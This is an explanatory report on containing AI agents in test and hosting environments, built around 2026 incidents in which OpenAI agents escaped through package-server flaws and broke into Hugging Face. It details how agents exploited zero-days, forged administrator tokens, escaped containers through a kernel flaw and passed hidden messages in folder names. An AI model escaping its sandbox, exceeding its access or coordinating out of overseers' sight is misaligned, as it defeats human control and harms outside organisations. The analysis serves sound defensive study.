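# Containing AI Systems in Development and Hosting Environments

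## What a development environment is and what has to be contained in it

A development environment is the set of computers, networks and supporting services that an AI developer uses to train and test its models. A model that only answers questions needs little from this environment, but many models now also work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser, and agents need a working computer. Containing an AI system means keeping the effects of its actions inside the environment. Hosting platforms, which store or run models, datasets and code that their users upload, have a related problem because they also process material from strangers. The two problems occurred together in 2026, when models under test at several organisations reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems, including a large hosting platform's.

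### The parts of an environment

The unit of work is the run, one attempt by an agent at one training or test task. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes runs at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The platform prepares an isolated machine with the files and programs for the task. The model reads files, issues commands, looks at the output and tries again. A scoring program then judges the result, for instance by checking whether repaired software passes its tests. Training uses the scores to adjust the model, while evaluation uses them only to measure it. One unit of the platform, about 160 servers, creates about 3 million of these machines a day, and half of them last less than about 17 minutes. At that rate nobody can read the agents' code before it runs. DeepSeek's engineers treat it as untrustworthy from the start because agents may corrupt files, exhaust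 resources or interfere with neighbouring runs.

The isolated machine, which engineers call a sandbox, is meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. It runs on a host, a physical server that many sandboxes share. The sandboxes also share services, which the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 describes fairly fully as they stood before that summer's incident. At OpenAI, each run had its own container (a light form of sandbox) inside a parent virtual machine (a heavier one). The agent typically had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of public software that programmers use to build most things.

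Packages normally come from public registries on the internet. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact those registries directly, so an internal server running JFrog's commercial product Artifactory fetched and stored packages for them. A web cache, governed by central rules, supplied internet pages to the runs that needed them. Depending on the task, runs were meant to have either no outbound access, which is the ability to open connections to other networks, or a little. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. This is sensible because taking over its container does not by itself let an agent change the network rules. OpenAI has since raised the security standards for these environments.

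A package server needs internet access to work. Any sandbox that is allowed to connect to the server therefore has an indirect network path to the internet through it, and the sandbox stays offline only as long as the server does nothing for it except deliver packages.

The last part is the credential, a password, token or key that grants access to a system. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server. Sharing a credential is convenient, but every run can then do whatever the credential permits, and the credential alone does not show which run took an action. The opposite approach is least privilege, which means giving each user, program or run only the access its task needs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management software Kubernetes, applies this principle to a single sandbox. The agent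 runs without administrator rights, cannot alter the system files, has no token for the system that manages the sandboxes, and has fixed limits on computing resources. DeepSeek also applies the principle to the network, so that a run can have access to the Python package registry but not the JavaScript one.

### Containers, virtual machines and the kernel

Containers and virtual machines differ in whether they share a kernel, the core of an operating system. To open a file or send data over a network, a program must make a request to the kernel, which allows or denies it. A container is a group of programs that the host's kernel limits to a restricted view of the system, with their own files and network. All containers on a machine share that kernel, so they start fast and use few resources. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system, including its own kernel, on simulated hardware.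 A program called a hypervisor simulates the hardware and keeps the virtual machines separate.

For code from a trusted colleague, the choice between a container and a virtual machine is mostly a matter of cost. With untrusted code, a container is only as safe as the kernel it shares with the host, which is a very large program with many points of entry. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a kernel bug in one container as a bug in all of them, because code that exploits it can take over the host and every other run on it. Exploiting the same bug inside a virtual machine gives an attacker control of only that machine's kernel. To reach the host, the attacker still has to find a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in the hardware it simulates.

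A virtual machine's extra kernel uses memory and slows start-up. A single DeepSeek server has run 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs, which are virtual machines with only a few simulated devices so that they start in a fraction of a second. Another compromise is gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of a container's requests before they reach the real kernel. Some developers appear to be moving towards virtual machines, the stronger boundary. The developer in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) began with gVisor alone and then moved part of its workload to microVMs, which also behave more like ordinary Linux. According to *Sandman* (2026), the Chinese developer of the Kimi models used Kubernetes for Kimi K2 in 2025 and microVMs for Kimi K3 in 2026. DeepSeek still uses containers for ordinary programming tasks but runs them inside virtual machines,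 so a kernel flaw exposes the containers in one virtual machine but not, by itself, the physical server.

A virtual machine is still not an absolute barrier. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) cite agents that have escaped from virtual machines as well as containers. They conclude that the access rules and credentials belong on a separate machine, which stays intact if the agent takes over its own.

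### Intruders coming in, models getting out

The older worry of security teams at AI companies is theft. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. Evaluators, the outside companies and public institutes that test developers' models, also hold things worth stealing. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reported that in March 2026 attackers took one of its keys for running public models. The newer worry is that a model will break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists three risks: the theft of weights, the company's own models hacking out of its systems, and outsiders using models to break in.

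At DeepSeek, the training and evaluation programs run on trusted servers, and the sandboxes execute only the commands that the model issues. The two networks are separate except for one server that passes requests between them. In such an arrangement, an agent can get out of its sandbox and act on distant machines while the model's weights stay where they were. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that no model copied itself out in any of the incidents.

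Much the same defences work against a thief who is already inside and an agent that is trying to leave, because both need a connection to the outside and credentials for other machines. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which obstructs both the theft of weights and an agent's attempts to reach the internet. The company also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, and required its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, which makes access to one machine less useful to a thief or an agent.

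The overlap is incomplete, however. A defence that only inspects what enters the environment does nothing about code that starts inside it. An agent under test often begins the run with a command line and a valid credential, both of which an intruder would have to work to obtain.

### Four ways a boundary fails

A zero-day flaw is a software vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists yet. An organization running the software has made no mistake and cannot repair the flaw, so its only protection is a second barrier built on different software. OpenAI's agents got out through zero-day flaws in the package server.

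Once the maker publishes a fix for a flaw, anyone who has not installed it is arguably worse off than before, because attackers can now read about the flaw too. A phone owner who puts off a security update for three months is in this position. JFrog's release notes for a corrected version of Artifactory, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to in July, list eight separately catalogued vulnerabilities, and any customer still running the older version is exposed to them.

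A misconfiguration is a setting that makes a system behave differently from what its operators intend or believe. For example, a parent might share family photographs with "anyone who has the link" and think that only the grandparents can see them. The software itself may have no defect to patch, and the operators learn of the error only by checking. An agent that uses a connection left open in this way has not escaped in the strict sense, because escape means getting past a boundary that was in place. Anthropic makes this distinction between its own cases, in which the models used an open path, and OpenAI's.

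Finally, a design can permit more than its makers realised. If a school blocks chat programs on its pupils' laptops but allows a shared word processor for homework, the pupils can chat in the margins of a document even though every setting is as the school intended. Similarly, a server that accepts files from many runs can carry messages between them, even if nobody planned for it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on the package server, using the credential OpenAI had issued to them and exploiting no vulnerability.

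These four categories differ in what the operators and the software's maker knew and intended, though an agent's actions can look much alike in all of them. One incident can also involve more than one category. At OpenAI, for example, the message-passing helped agents find and share ways to get out. The distinction is still useful because it helps a company fix what failed, rather than buy a stronger hypervisor after a misconfiguration or recheck its settings after a zero-day flaw.

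### Capture-the-flag tests and ExploitGym

Most of the 2026 incidents began in tests of a model's ability to attack computers. The usual format is capture the flag, which human security specialists also use for practice. The model receives a fictional scenario and learns that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. Its task is to break in and retrieve the flag, and no one prescribes a method. Scoring is easy because breaking in is supposed to be the only way to get the flag. Anthropic has run such tests since February 2025, starting with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges.

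*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark behind OpenAI's incident, concentrates on one stage of an attack. Each of its 898 tasks is based on a flaw that once existed in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a harmless input that triggers it, and must turn that input into an attack that runs code with privileges it should not have. Each target contains a freshly generated flag that only such code can read. A second model reads the record of the run to check whether the agent used the intended flaw.

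With a two-hour limit and the target software's usual protections switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The models captured 226 and 210 flags respectively, but the additional flags came from runs in which they got in by a different route from the one in the task. Sometimes the agent found a more useful flaw near the intended one. In a few runs, it abandoned the intended flaw as unworkable and searched for a new one.

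In each kernel task, the agent starts in a restricted sandbox within a virtual machine and has to take control of the kernel, as it would to break out of a container through the kernel. GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times and Mythos Preview 12 times, and no other model succeeded more than once. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with standard protections on, 8 of GPT-5.5's and 3 of Mythos Preview's still worked. So by May 2026 the best models could sometimes take control of a shared kernel, at least when someone had pointed out the flaw.

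The benchmark's makers also limited what the agents could reach while they worked. Under the rule Willison (2026) quotes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, outbound connections could go only to an approved list of sites for packages and building tools. This is a common compromise, and it makes the services on the list part of the boundary.

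Released models come with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default classifiers on, they stopped GPT-5.5 before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of tasks, and in the rest the model never got beyond looking around. This result measures the classifiers rather than the model's capabilities. Developers want to know what the model can do without classifiers, because someone may learn to bypass them, and this determines how strong the safeguards for release need to be. They therefore run capability tests with the classifiers off. The model's training still makes it refuse some requests. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks with the classifiers off.

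This reasoning seems sound, but acting on it removes one layer of protection from the tests that instruct a model to attack something. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only with proper containment. It adds that cyber evaluations favour persistence and ingenuity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. At that scale, behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand runs will eventually appear.

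Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the resulting incidents involved different failures. The public has tended to treat them as one story. In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a zero-day flaw in the package server at OpenAI, reached the internet and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in four incidents across seven runs, the earliest in January 2026. These happened during tests, built by the evaluator Irregular, that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions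 against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs in late July 2026. None of these actions involved an escape from the sandbox.

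## Zero-day flaws: how agents left OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package server in May 2026, and again on 8 July, two days after OpenAI replaced it. The July exit led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Nearly everything known about how the agents got out comes from OpenAI's August technical report. The main independent account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mostly covers what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. Accounts of the environment's design and the events of May and June therefore depend on OpenAI's own statements and the work of CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged to validate its key findings.

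### Who could reach whom

OpenAI expected its package server, Artifactory, to reduce the runs' direct contact with the internet and make installation more reliable. The network rules outside each run's container were meant to block uncontrolled outbound traffic and forbidden sites, and to let staff trace network activity to its source. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called the environment "highly isolated" and said its only network access was for installing packages.

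This graph shows which connections the isolation allowed and which it blocked. An arrow means the system on the left can open a connection to the system on the right, and a cross means it cannot.

```
run A ───┐
run B ───┼───> package server ───> public internet
run C ───┘

some runs ───> web cache ───> public internet (under central rules)

run A ───X───> run B
run A ───X───> public internet
```

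Two arrows in a row lead from a run to the internet, forming the indirect network path. As OpenAI intended, no arrow leads there directly.

An agent that can reach a server with internet access still needs a way to use that server's connections. One way is to exploit a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets outsiders make a server send requests to addresses they choose, even though the server stays under its owner's control. The agent can also take over the server and use every connection it has. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that, in general, a program that can take over a permitted destination can reach everything that destination can reach. GitLab, which sells software development tools, adds that people who write lists of permitted destinations usually consider what data could leave through each one but seldom consider what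 the destination itself can reach.

The system in the middle can be much simpler than a package server. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes an earlier weakness in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked web traffic but allowed look-ups in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Researchers at the security company Check Point showed that these look-ups could carry data out and commands in, and OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026.

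The graph also has no arrow between run A and run B, but both have an arrow to the same server, so they can communicate if one can leave something there that the other can see. Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate, as METR points out, so agents could see which packages other runs were fetching even before anyone had left a message. It also caches what it fetches to answer later requests faster. A run with permission only to read can therefore write to the server in a small way, because its requests change what the server stores. In July some agents requested web pages with invented names, and the names stayed in the cache for others to read.

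### From a stray file to the first exit

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. According to OpenAI's table of events, an agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, so agents had been able to store files there for at least 18 days before any of them tried to get out.

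Four days later another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note on the server asking for it. By 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

None of this required a software flaw, because the credential the runs shared for installing packages also let them write to shared storage. The storage kept their messages, and the credential gave every run the same rights to them. Marius Horatau, a security engineer and one of OpenAI's more thorough critics, concludes in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that OpenAI had in effect built the message board itself, unintentionally.

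The notes did more damage because they remained available after the runs ended. Normally, what an agent learns about its environment is lost with its sandbox, and the next agent starts from nothing. With a message board, an agent can read about another's failed attempt and avoid repeating it. OpenAI found that the first agents to get out relied partly on information from the board.

The agents got out on 26 May, when Artifactory sent a request to an outside host on an agent's behalf. The server's job was to fetch packages from the internet, but the limit on what it would fetch failed because a request forgery flaw let agents choose other things. It is a little unclear how far this access went at first, because OpenAI's table lists the 26 May request as opening up arbitrary outside hosts but dates the first request to an arbitrary destination to 4 June.

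Agents in an unrelated workload found a second indirect path on the same evening. They were allowed to read internet pages through the web cache, and they came across six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. They used one to set up a small relay program on Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting users' applications. Five minutes after they deployed it, the relay was passing on a Google search. They then used it to set up another relay. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July break-in. Even a flawless package server would not have sealed the environment, because this path went from the run through the web cache to a hosted program, and from there to the internet. Any permitted site that runs its visitors' code adds another possible path out.

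### Control of the server

Until late June, the agents could only ask the server to carry out tasks for them, though these tasks grew more ambitious. On 12 June, Artifactory sent a request to its own internal address for an agent and returned the answer, which was only a version number. By 17 June, agents were holding two-way exchanges on a second Artifactory server. Drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI began training a new experimental model for persistence on 11 June. The model had access to Artifactory and the messages that earlier agents had left there.

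On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a zero-day flaw in an old JFrog function that renews access tokens. Each token carries a digital signature so that the server can tell its own tokens from forgeries. The function did not check the signature properly, so an agent that started with the ordinary shared credential gained administrator access. JFrog was responsible for the authentication flaw, but OpenAI contributed to the failure by giving a great many runs at once the credential that served as the starting point for exploiting it.

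Within 22 minutes the agents had created two administrator accounts of their own, so cancelling the token they had obtained would no longer have removed them. They also began installing plug-ins, which are extensions that let them run commands on the server. The first confirmed use of a plug-in came on 29 June. The agents could now use the package server's internet connection directly, without having to trick the server into fetching things for them. An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the evaluation, but they let it continue.

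### The rebuild of 5 and 6 July

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Investigators found the extra account and the plug-ins the next day, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI started a new instance on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The company believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

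At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent opened a public bug-tracking page on the internet. The earliest runs in METR's data had started at about 21:00 on 7 July, so the agents may have found the new way out in only about three hours. Each of OpenAI's repairs had been partial and left the agents something they could still use.

| OpenAI's change | What it stopped | What agents used afterwards |
|---|---|---|
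| Replaced the server with a fresh instance | The existing messages, accounts and plug-ins were gone | Folder names on the new server, as a place for messages |
| Removed the shared credential from new runs | The June takeover lost its starting point | Functions that answered without any credential |
| Blocked the functions with the known flaw | June's route to administrator access closed | Other functions that would still fetch from outside |
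| Restricted the kinds of request a run could make | Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July | Requests of a kind the server still accepted |

The block on administrator access held for several days. On 9 July agents obtained access tokens valid for a year without presenting any credential, but they failed to turn them into administrator rights. On 8 July the agents had only needed the server to fetch one page, which required much less than control of it.

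The message board came back the same day and grew far larger than before. Agents could create folders on the server using only the permissions needed to install packages, so they wrote their messages in the folder names. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They split the files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and put one piece in each folder name. These counts are approximate because METR had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and those agents made mistakes. But the overall picture is hard to doubt, because even after METR set the messages aside, fewer than 5% of the remaining entries in that part of the cache looked like ordinary use of a package server.

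### Why the path stayed open

OpenAI's repairs removed a flaw and some messages but left both arrows in the graph, so runs could still contact the server and the server could still contact the internet. Any other flaw that made the server fetch on request would reopen the path, and Artifactory had others. Willison noted that JFrog's July release notes credit OpenAI with finding all eight vulnerabilities they list. Starting on 9 July, an agent used another zero-day flaw to plant a false program image in the server's cache.

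A large number of runs also makes it likely that at least one will find whatever flaws remain. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in 10,000 would find a new way out. Among 10,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. Among 30,000 runs, it is about 95%. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of runs after the restart. If agents share a message board, a single success lets out every agent that reads the message instead of just the one that found the flaw.

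The third reason is the model's training. Clearing the server erased what earlier agents had written there, but the agents of 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the first exit were open, and training had sometimes rewarded it for solving tasks by such means. When OpenAI later reviewed the model's written reasoning from one of its training runs, it found that the model had probed the surrounding infrastructure more often as training went on. METR's account fits this, since two separate boards appeared on 8 July about five hours apart and the agent that founded the second did not know about the first. These agents were apparently disposed to look for a trick rather than remembering a particular one, and a new server does not change that disposition.

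### Control of the virtual machine

Container isolation failed on 9 July, when an agent gained full administrator control of the virtual machine around its container. Later that night, a second agent independently did the same. OpenAI's report does not describe the mechanism, so it is unclear whether the cause was a zero-day flaw, a known but unpatched flaw, or a misconfiguration.

The second agent then tried to connect to the internet from the virtual machine, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection. Keeping the network rules separate from the container had worked as intended. The agent then connected through Artifactory instead.

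Breaking out of the container was neither enough to reach the internet nor necessary, since other agents had been online since the day before. This corrects two earlier accounts. In its first disclosure, OpenAI described agents that moved from machine to machine inside the research environment until they reached one with internet access. *Black Hat 2026* (2026), SC Media's report on OpenAI's conference talk, traced the Hugging Face attack to a second zero-day flaw that let agents run their own code on Artifactory. OpenAI's August report dates that takeover to 13 July, five days after agents got out again on 8 July. To get out that day, they only needed the server to fetch something for them.

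### New capability or old mistake

People who accept this sequence of events still disagree about its lesson. OpenAI draws a conclusion about what models can now do, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents found unknown flaws in commercial software, without its source code, and built working attacks on them.
2. They did this as a group. Runs passed on their discoveries, and later runs combined flaws, credentials and permissions that look minor when someone assesses them one at a time.
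3. Organisations have planned their defences on the assumption that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds in order and can only go as fast as human attention allows.
4. That assumption is now false, so defences that depend on it have to change.

OpenAI writes that least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication matter as much as ever, but that no single control should be fully trusted.

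Many security engineers see a familiar mistake. Horatau makes the fullest case:

1. OpenAI used these sandboxes to test models on attacking software, so it should have treated the code inside as hostile.
2. Designers of sandboxes for hostile code, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually break some part, and they limit what the attacker gains by it.
3. At OpenAI every run could reach and write to one service that had an internet connection, and many runs logged in to it as the same user.
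4. The isolation was therefore bad by design, and almost everything that OpenAI presents as a capability result is a joint product of the model and its environment.

Others agree. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls the environment "a sandbox with a hole". In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says such tests should run on machines with no internet connection.

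The first of OpenAI's premises seems well supported. The flaws were real and new, JFrog has credited OpenAI with finding them, and METR read the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access. Good evidence also supports the second premise. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone, though it had difficulty telling how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

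The third premise needs more care, because the first exit was not especially fast. Eighteen days passed between the failed attempt of 8 May and the first success, and the agents took another month to gain control of the server. WeLiveSecurity (2026), the blog of the security company ESET, concluded from the Black Hat talk that the attack was not lightning-fast, and blamed humans for failing to control the agents. A capable human team with a valid login might have done the same in that time. The agents' return in July, within hours of a rebuild, is much better evidence for OpenAI's point.

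OpenAI's argument also explains little about the events of 12 May, because leaving a note on a server that accepts notes takes no great skill. OpenAI says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. That is believable for April, but new capability was a weaker excuse by July, when its agents had been reaching the internet on and off for weeks and an internal team had observed some of this around 26 May. The Stack, a technology news site, found a talk from 1 July in which the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned that overzealous models might try to take control of the machines they run on. Bhardwaj argued for microVMs, which would have strengthened the sandbox's isolation, but the agents got out through a service outside the sandbox.

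SANS Internet Storm Center adds a reason for suspicion: when a company announces that its model escaped and hacked a partner, it also advertises the model. That is fair, although several of the critics work for companies that sell security tools or advice.

Horatau's design argument also has gaps. GitLab observes that the machines that build and test software at many companies have the same structure, running code behind a list of permitted services. If this design is a mistake, much of the industry is making it, mostly without agents or anyone else escaping. With an ordinary program in the sandbox, the indirect path is dangerous only if somebody takes the trouble to find an unknown flaw in a commercial product. OpenAI's agents took that trouble thousands of times because a spreadsheet or a test problem was in their way. Horatau's argument explains why there was a way out, but not why the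 agents found it, which OpenAI's argument explains.

Critics also tend to leave out the drawbacks of the alternative. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need a caching server because they could have sent requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only store. With tens of thousands of runs, people could not review each request, and an automated agent that fetched packages from the internet on request would be close to a package server itself. The proposal works best if someone fills the store before the runs begin. That would have removed shared writes and on-request fetching, and with them every exit through Artifactory. But it does not suit tasks that need live web pages, and someone has to keep the store up to date. OpenHands' *Agent Sandboxing*, which recommends this kind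 of isolation, acknowledges that the upkeep is a real burden.

Some early criticism was factually wrong. Jen Waltz, a security consultant quoted by TechTarget, said the sandbox had worked exactly as designed and only the surrounding environment had failed. The loss of two virtual machines on 9 July contradicts this. Mogull thought the system appeared to have been unmonitored, but OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert in June.

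The design argument seems the stronger of the two for explaining the exit. An agent with full control of a virtual machine got no further when the network boundary had no service in it to exploit. Agents got out in May and again in July, when the boundary did have such a service. The case where the agent was stopped is only one observation from one night. A real test would put the same model in the same environment without the shared server and give it as many attempts. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment altogether after 20 July.

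OpenAI's argument is stronger for other organisations. Most do not run hostile code on purpose, and their internal services have flaws that have stayed harmless because finding them took more expert labour than they were worth. The SANS Internet Storm Center takes roughly this position, arguing that the agents used ordinary techniques with unusual autonomy. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told IT Brew that OpenAI had perhaps been a little sloppy with its evaluations, and also that there was now real potential for security incidents. A company that agrees with both statements would begin by listing the services its least trusted code can contact, then list what each of those services can contact.

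## Third-party software as part of the boundary

Most services on such a list would be software the company did not write. OpenAI set the network rules around its sandboxes, but JFrog wrote the code that determined which requests the package server would carry out, and errors in that code opened OpenAI's boundary. In this sense, the boundary includes everything a sandbox runs on or can contact, whoever made it.

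AI developers depend on outside software in three main ways, which differ in who can repair a fault. A supplier's product such as Artifactory runs on the developer's own machines, so the supplier has to write the fix and the developer has to install it. Public packages and container images arrive automatically from people the developer has never dealt with, and the main danger is a malicious new version. Outside services, such as rented software for managing sales, run on the supplier's machines, so the developer can't patch them, but it decides which data and credentials to give them.

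### JFrog's fixes of July and August

JFrog released version 7.161.15 of Artifactory on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, JFrog's release notes for customers who run the product themselves, now lists nine vulnerabilities that this version fixes, one more than Willison counted in July. Each is in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the public register of known software flaws. Three are server-side request forgery flaws, the class that let OpenAI's agents out in May. Another could let an attacker run code on the server through a malicious package.

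JFrog rated five of the nine as high in severity, four as medium and none as critical. But it warned that an attacker could chain several of them into a critical attack on a server that allows anonymous access, which means people can use it without logging in. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for production systems. OpenAI's rebuilt server seems to have allowed it, or something close to it, because OpenAI describes parts of the server's cache as anonymously readable.

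On the same day, JFrog published records of four more flaws, which it had already fixed in earlier versions. One of these, a failure to check a token's signature properly, matches OpenAI's account of the June takeover. This connection is inferred, since neither company had linked any record to the incident when The Hacker News reported on the records. Customers who had put off the earlier upgrades learned about these flaws at the same time as any attacker who reads the catalogue.

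JFrog listed another 21 vulnerabilities on 12 August, four on 25 August and one on 28 August, bringing the total to 35 in 32 days for a single branch, JFrog's term for a release line it maintains in parallel with others. Many of the flaws also affect much older branches, so the code had probably not become worse. More likely, people and models were looking harder. Yoav Landman, JFrog's chief technology officer, wrote that a zero-day flaw that sits for weeks after a model finds it is "a gift to attackers".

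### From a published fix to an installed one

The most serious of them was CVE-2026-82329, which JFrog fixed on 28 August. JFrog describes it as an authentication weakness that let anyone who could reach the server over a network become an administrator without a login. The default configuration was vulnerable, so customers who had followed July's advice about anonymous access were still exposed. Customers who had installed the 25 August update were exposed too. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329*, lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

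JFrog repaired its cloud service itself, and customers there had nothing to do. Everyone else had to install an update. Fastly, a company that carries and filters web traffic for other businesses, counted the attempts to exploit the flaw that crossed its network:

| Date | Attempts | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | None | JFrog publishes the flaw and the fix |
| 29–30 August | Single digits | Weekend |
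| 31 August | About 75,000 | Security companies and researchers account for about 73,000 |
| 1 September | About 171,000 | A working attack becomes public |
| 2 September | About 406,000 | Highest number of attacking addresses so far |

Excluding security companies' own tests, the attempts rose from about 2,000 on Monday to 171,000 on Tuesday. A company whose administrators first saw the notice on Monday morning therefore had roughly one working day before anyone could download the attack. Many companies schedule monthly updates for a server that every team depends on, which would have been far too slow for this flaw.

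The counts need some care because they measure attempts, many of them against machines that did not run Artifactory. The attackers tried thousands of addresses without checking first. Fastly also has a commercial interest, since it sells a filter that blocks the attack. But Fastly is not the only source of evidence that attackers have used the flaw. On 2 September, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

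Besides reading the notice, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker changed. According to The Stack's *JFrog Artifactory attackers are minting admin keys*, this comparison and the public attack program together indicated how the flaw worked.

Administrators have reasons to delay an update. The July release that fixed the nine flaws also replaced the version of Java inside the product, added two new services, and tightened a control in a way that could break existing links to outside code. A careful administrator would want to test these changes on a spare machine before interrupting hundreds of programmers' work. JFrog also put the July fixes and the 28 August fix into its older supported branches, so that customers could install them without the other changes. But many of the flaws it published on 12 August are fixed only in what were then its two newest branches.

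Customers on unsupported versions were worse off. JFrog supports each branch for 18 months, and support for branch 7.104 ended on 30 July, 29 days before the fix. Bissett (2026) points out in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day* that JFrog's notice does not list 7.104 or anything older as affected or fixed. Bissett does not call those versions vulnerable, since nobody with access to the source code has said they are. Their users cannot find out from JFrog whether they are exposed, and if they are, they will not get a patch. Their only supported option is to upgrade to a newer branch, which people on old versions have usually been avoiding.

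Installing the fix may not remove an intruder's access. An intruder who became an administrator on 1 September could have created access tokens that still worked after an update on 3 September. Fastly therefore advises anyone who was exposed to replace keys, cancel tokens issued since 28 August and look for unfamiliar accounts. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where agents had stolen the key its package server used to sign tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found that key, and code for using it, in the server's cache. They made themselves a new administrator token without having to break in again or keep a hidden program running.

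JFrog has since tried to slow attackers by giving them less information. By October it had put its downloads behind a login, and on the 26th it announced fixes for several high-severity flaws but withheld the details to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. This removes the easiest source of information, though anyone with a customer's login can presumably still compare two versions to look for the flaws. Customers must also decide whether to interrupt their work for a flaw they know almost nothing about. Given how quickly attackers moved in September, this approach seems reasonable, provided customers treat every unexplained security update as urgent.

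JFrog also relies on other suppliers. On 2 November it replaced vulnerable third-party components in Artifactory, including parts of the programming languages Go, Python and Java. A flaw in such a component remains in an AI developer's copy of Artifactory until JFrog notices it and releases a new version, and the developer installs that version.

### The kernel flaw of 19 July

OpenAI's agents also exploited a flaw that was already public. On 19 July, agents checked their machine's Linux kernel version and found that it contained a recent vulnerability, CVE-2026-53362. They retrieved an existing attack, adapted it to the machine and used it to escape from one of the package server's containers. This gave them full control of the host, and from there they moved to other machines in the research environment. The same day, agents also set up public connection points that could have exposed a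 small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

Adapting the attack took much less skill than the zero-day attacks or ExploitGym's kernel tasks, because someone else had already built most of it. A model much less capable than frontier models might have managed the adaptation, so an out-of-date kernel is a risk in many more environments than OpenAI's.

It is harder to say how far OpenAI was at fault. Its report calls the vulnerability recent but does not say when a fix became available for these machines, so the company may have been slow or may have had only a few days. Either way, the episode weakens the common assumption that patching internal machines can wait because attackers cannot reach them. That assumption holds for an office network with nobody hostile inside, but a host that runs attack-capable agents has a potential attacker on it from the start of every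 test. Its kernel therefore deserves to be patched as urgently as that of a server on the open internet.

### Packages and images that arrive automatically

When a programmer at a large developer installs a public package, the installer also fetches the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on, often in the newest compatible version, so nobody chooses each one by hand. Some packages run code during installation. Anyone who gains control of a popular package's publishing account can therefore run code on many machines without attacking any of them directly. Even obscure packages can spread quickly. According to GovTech, fifteen systems downloaded a malicious package that a Claude model published during a test, although it was public for only about an hour.

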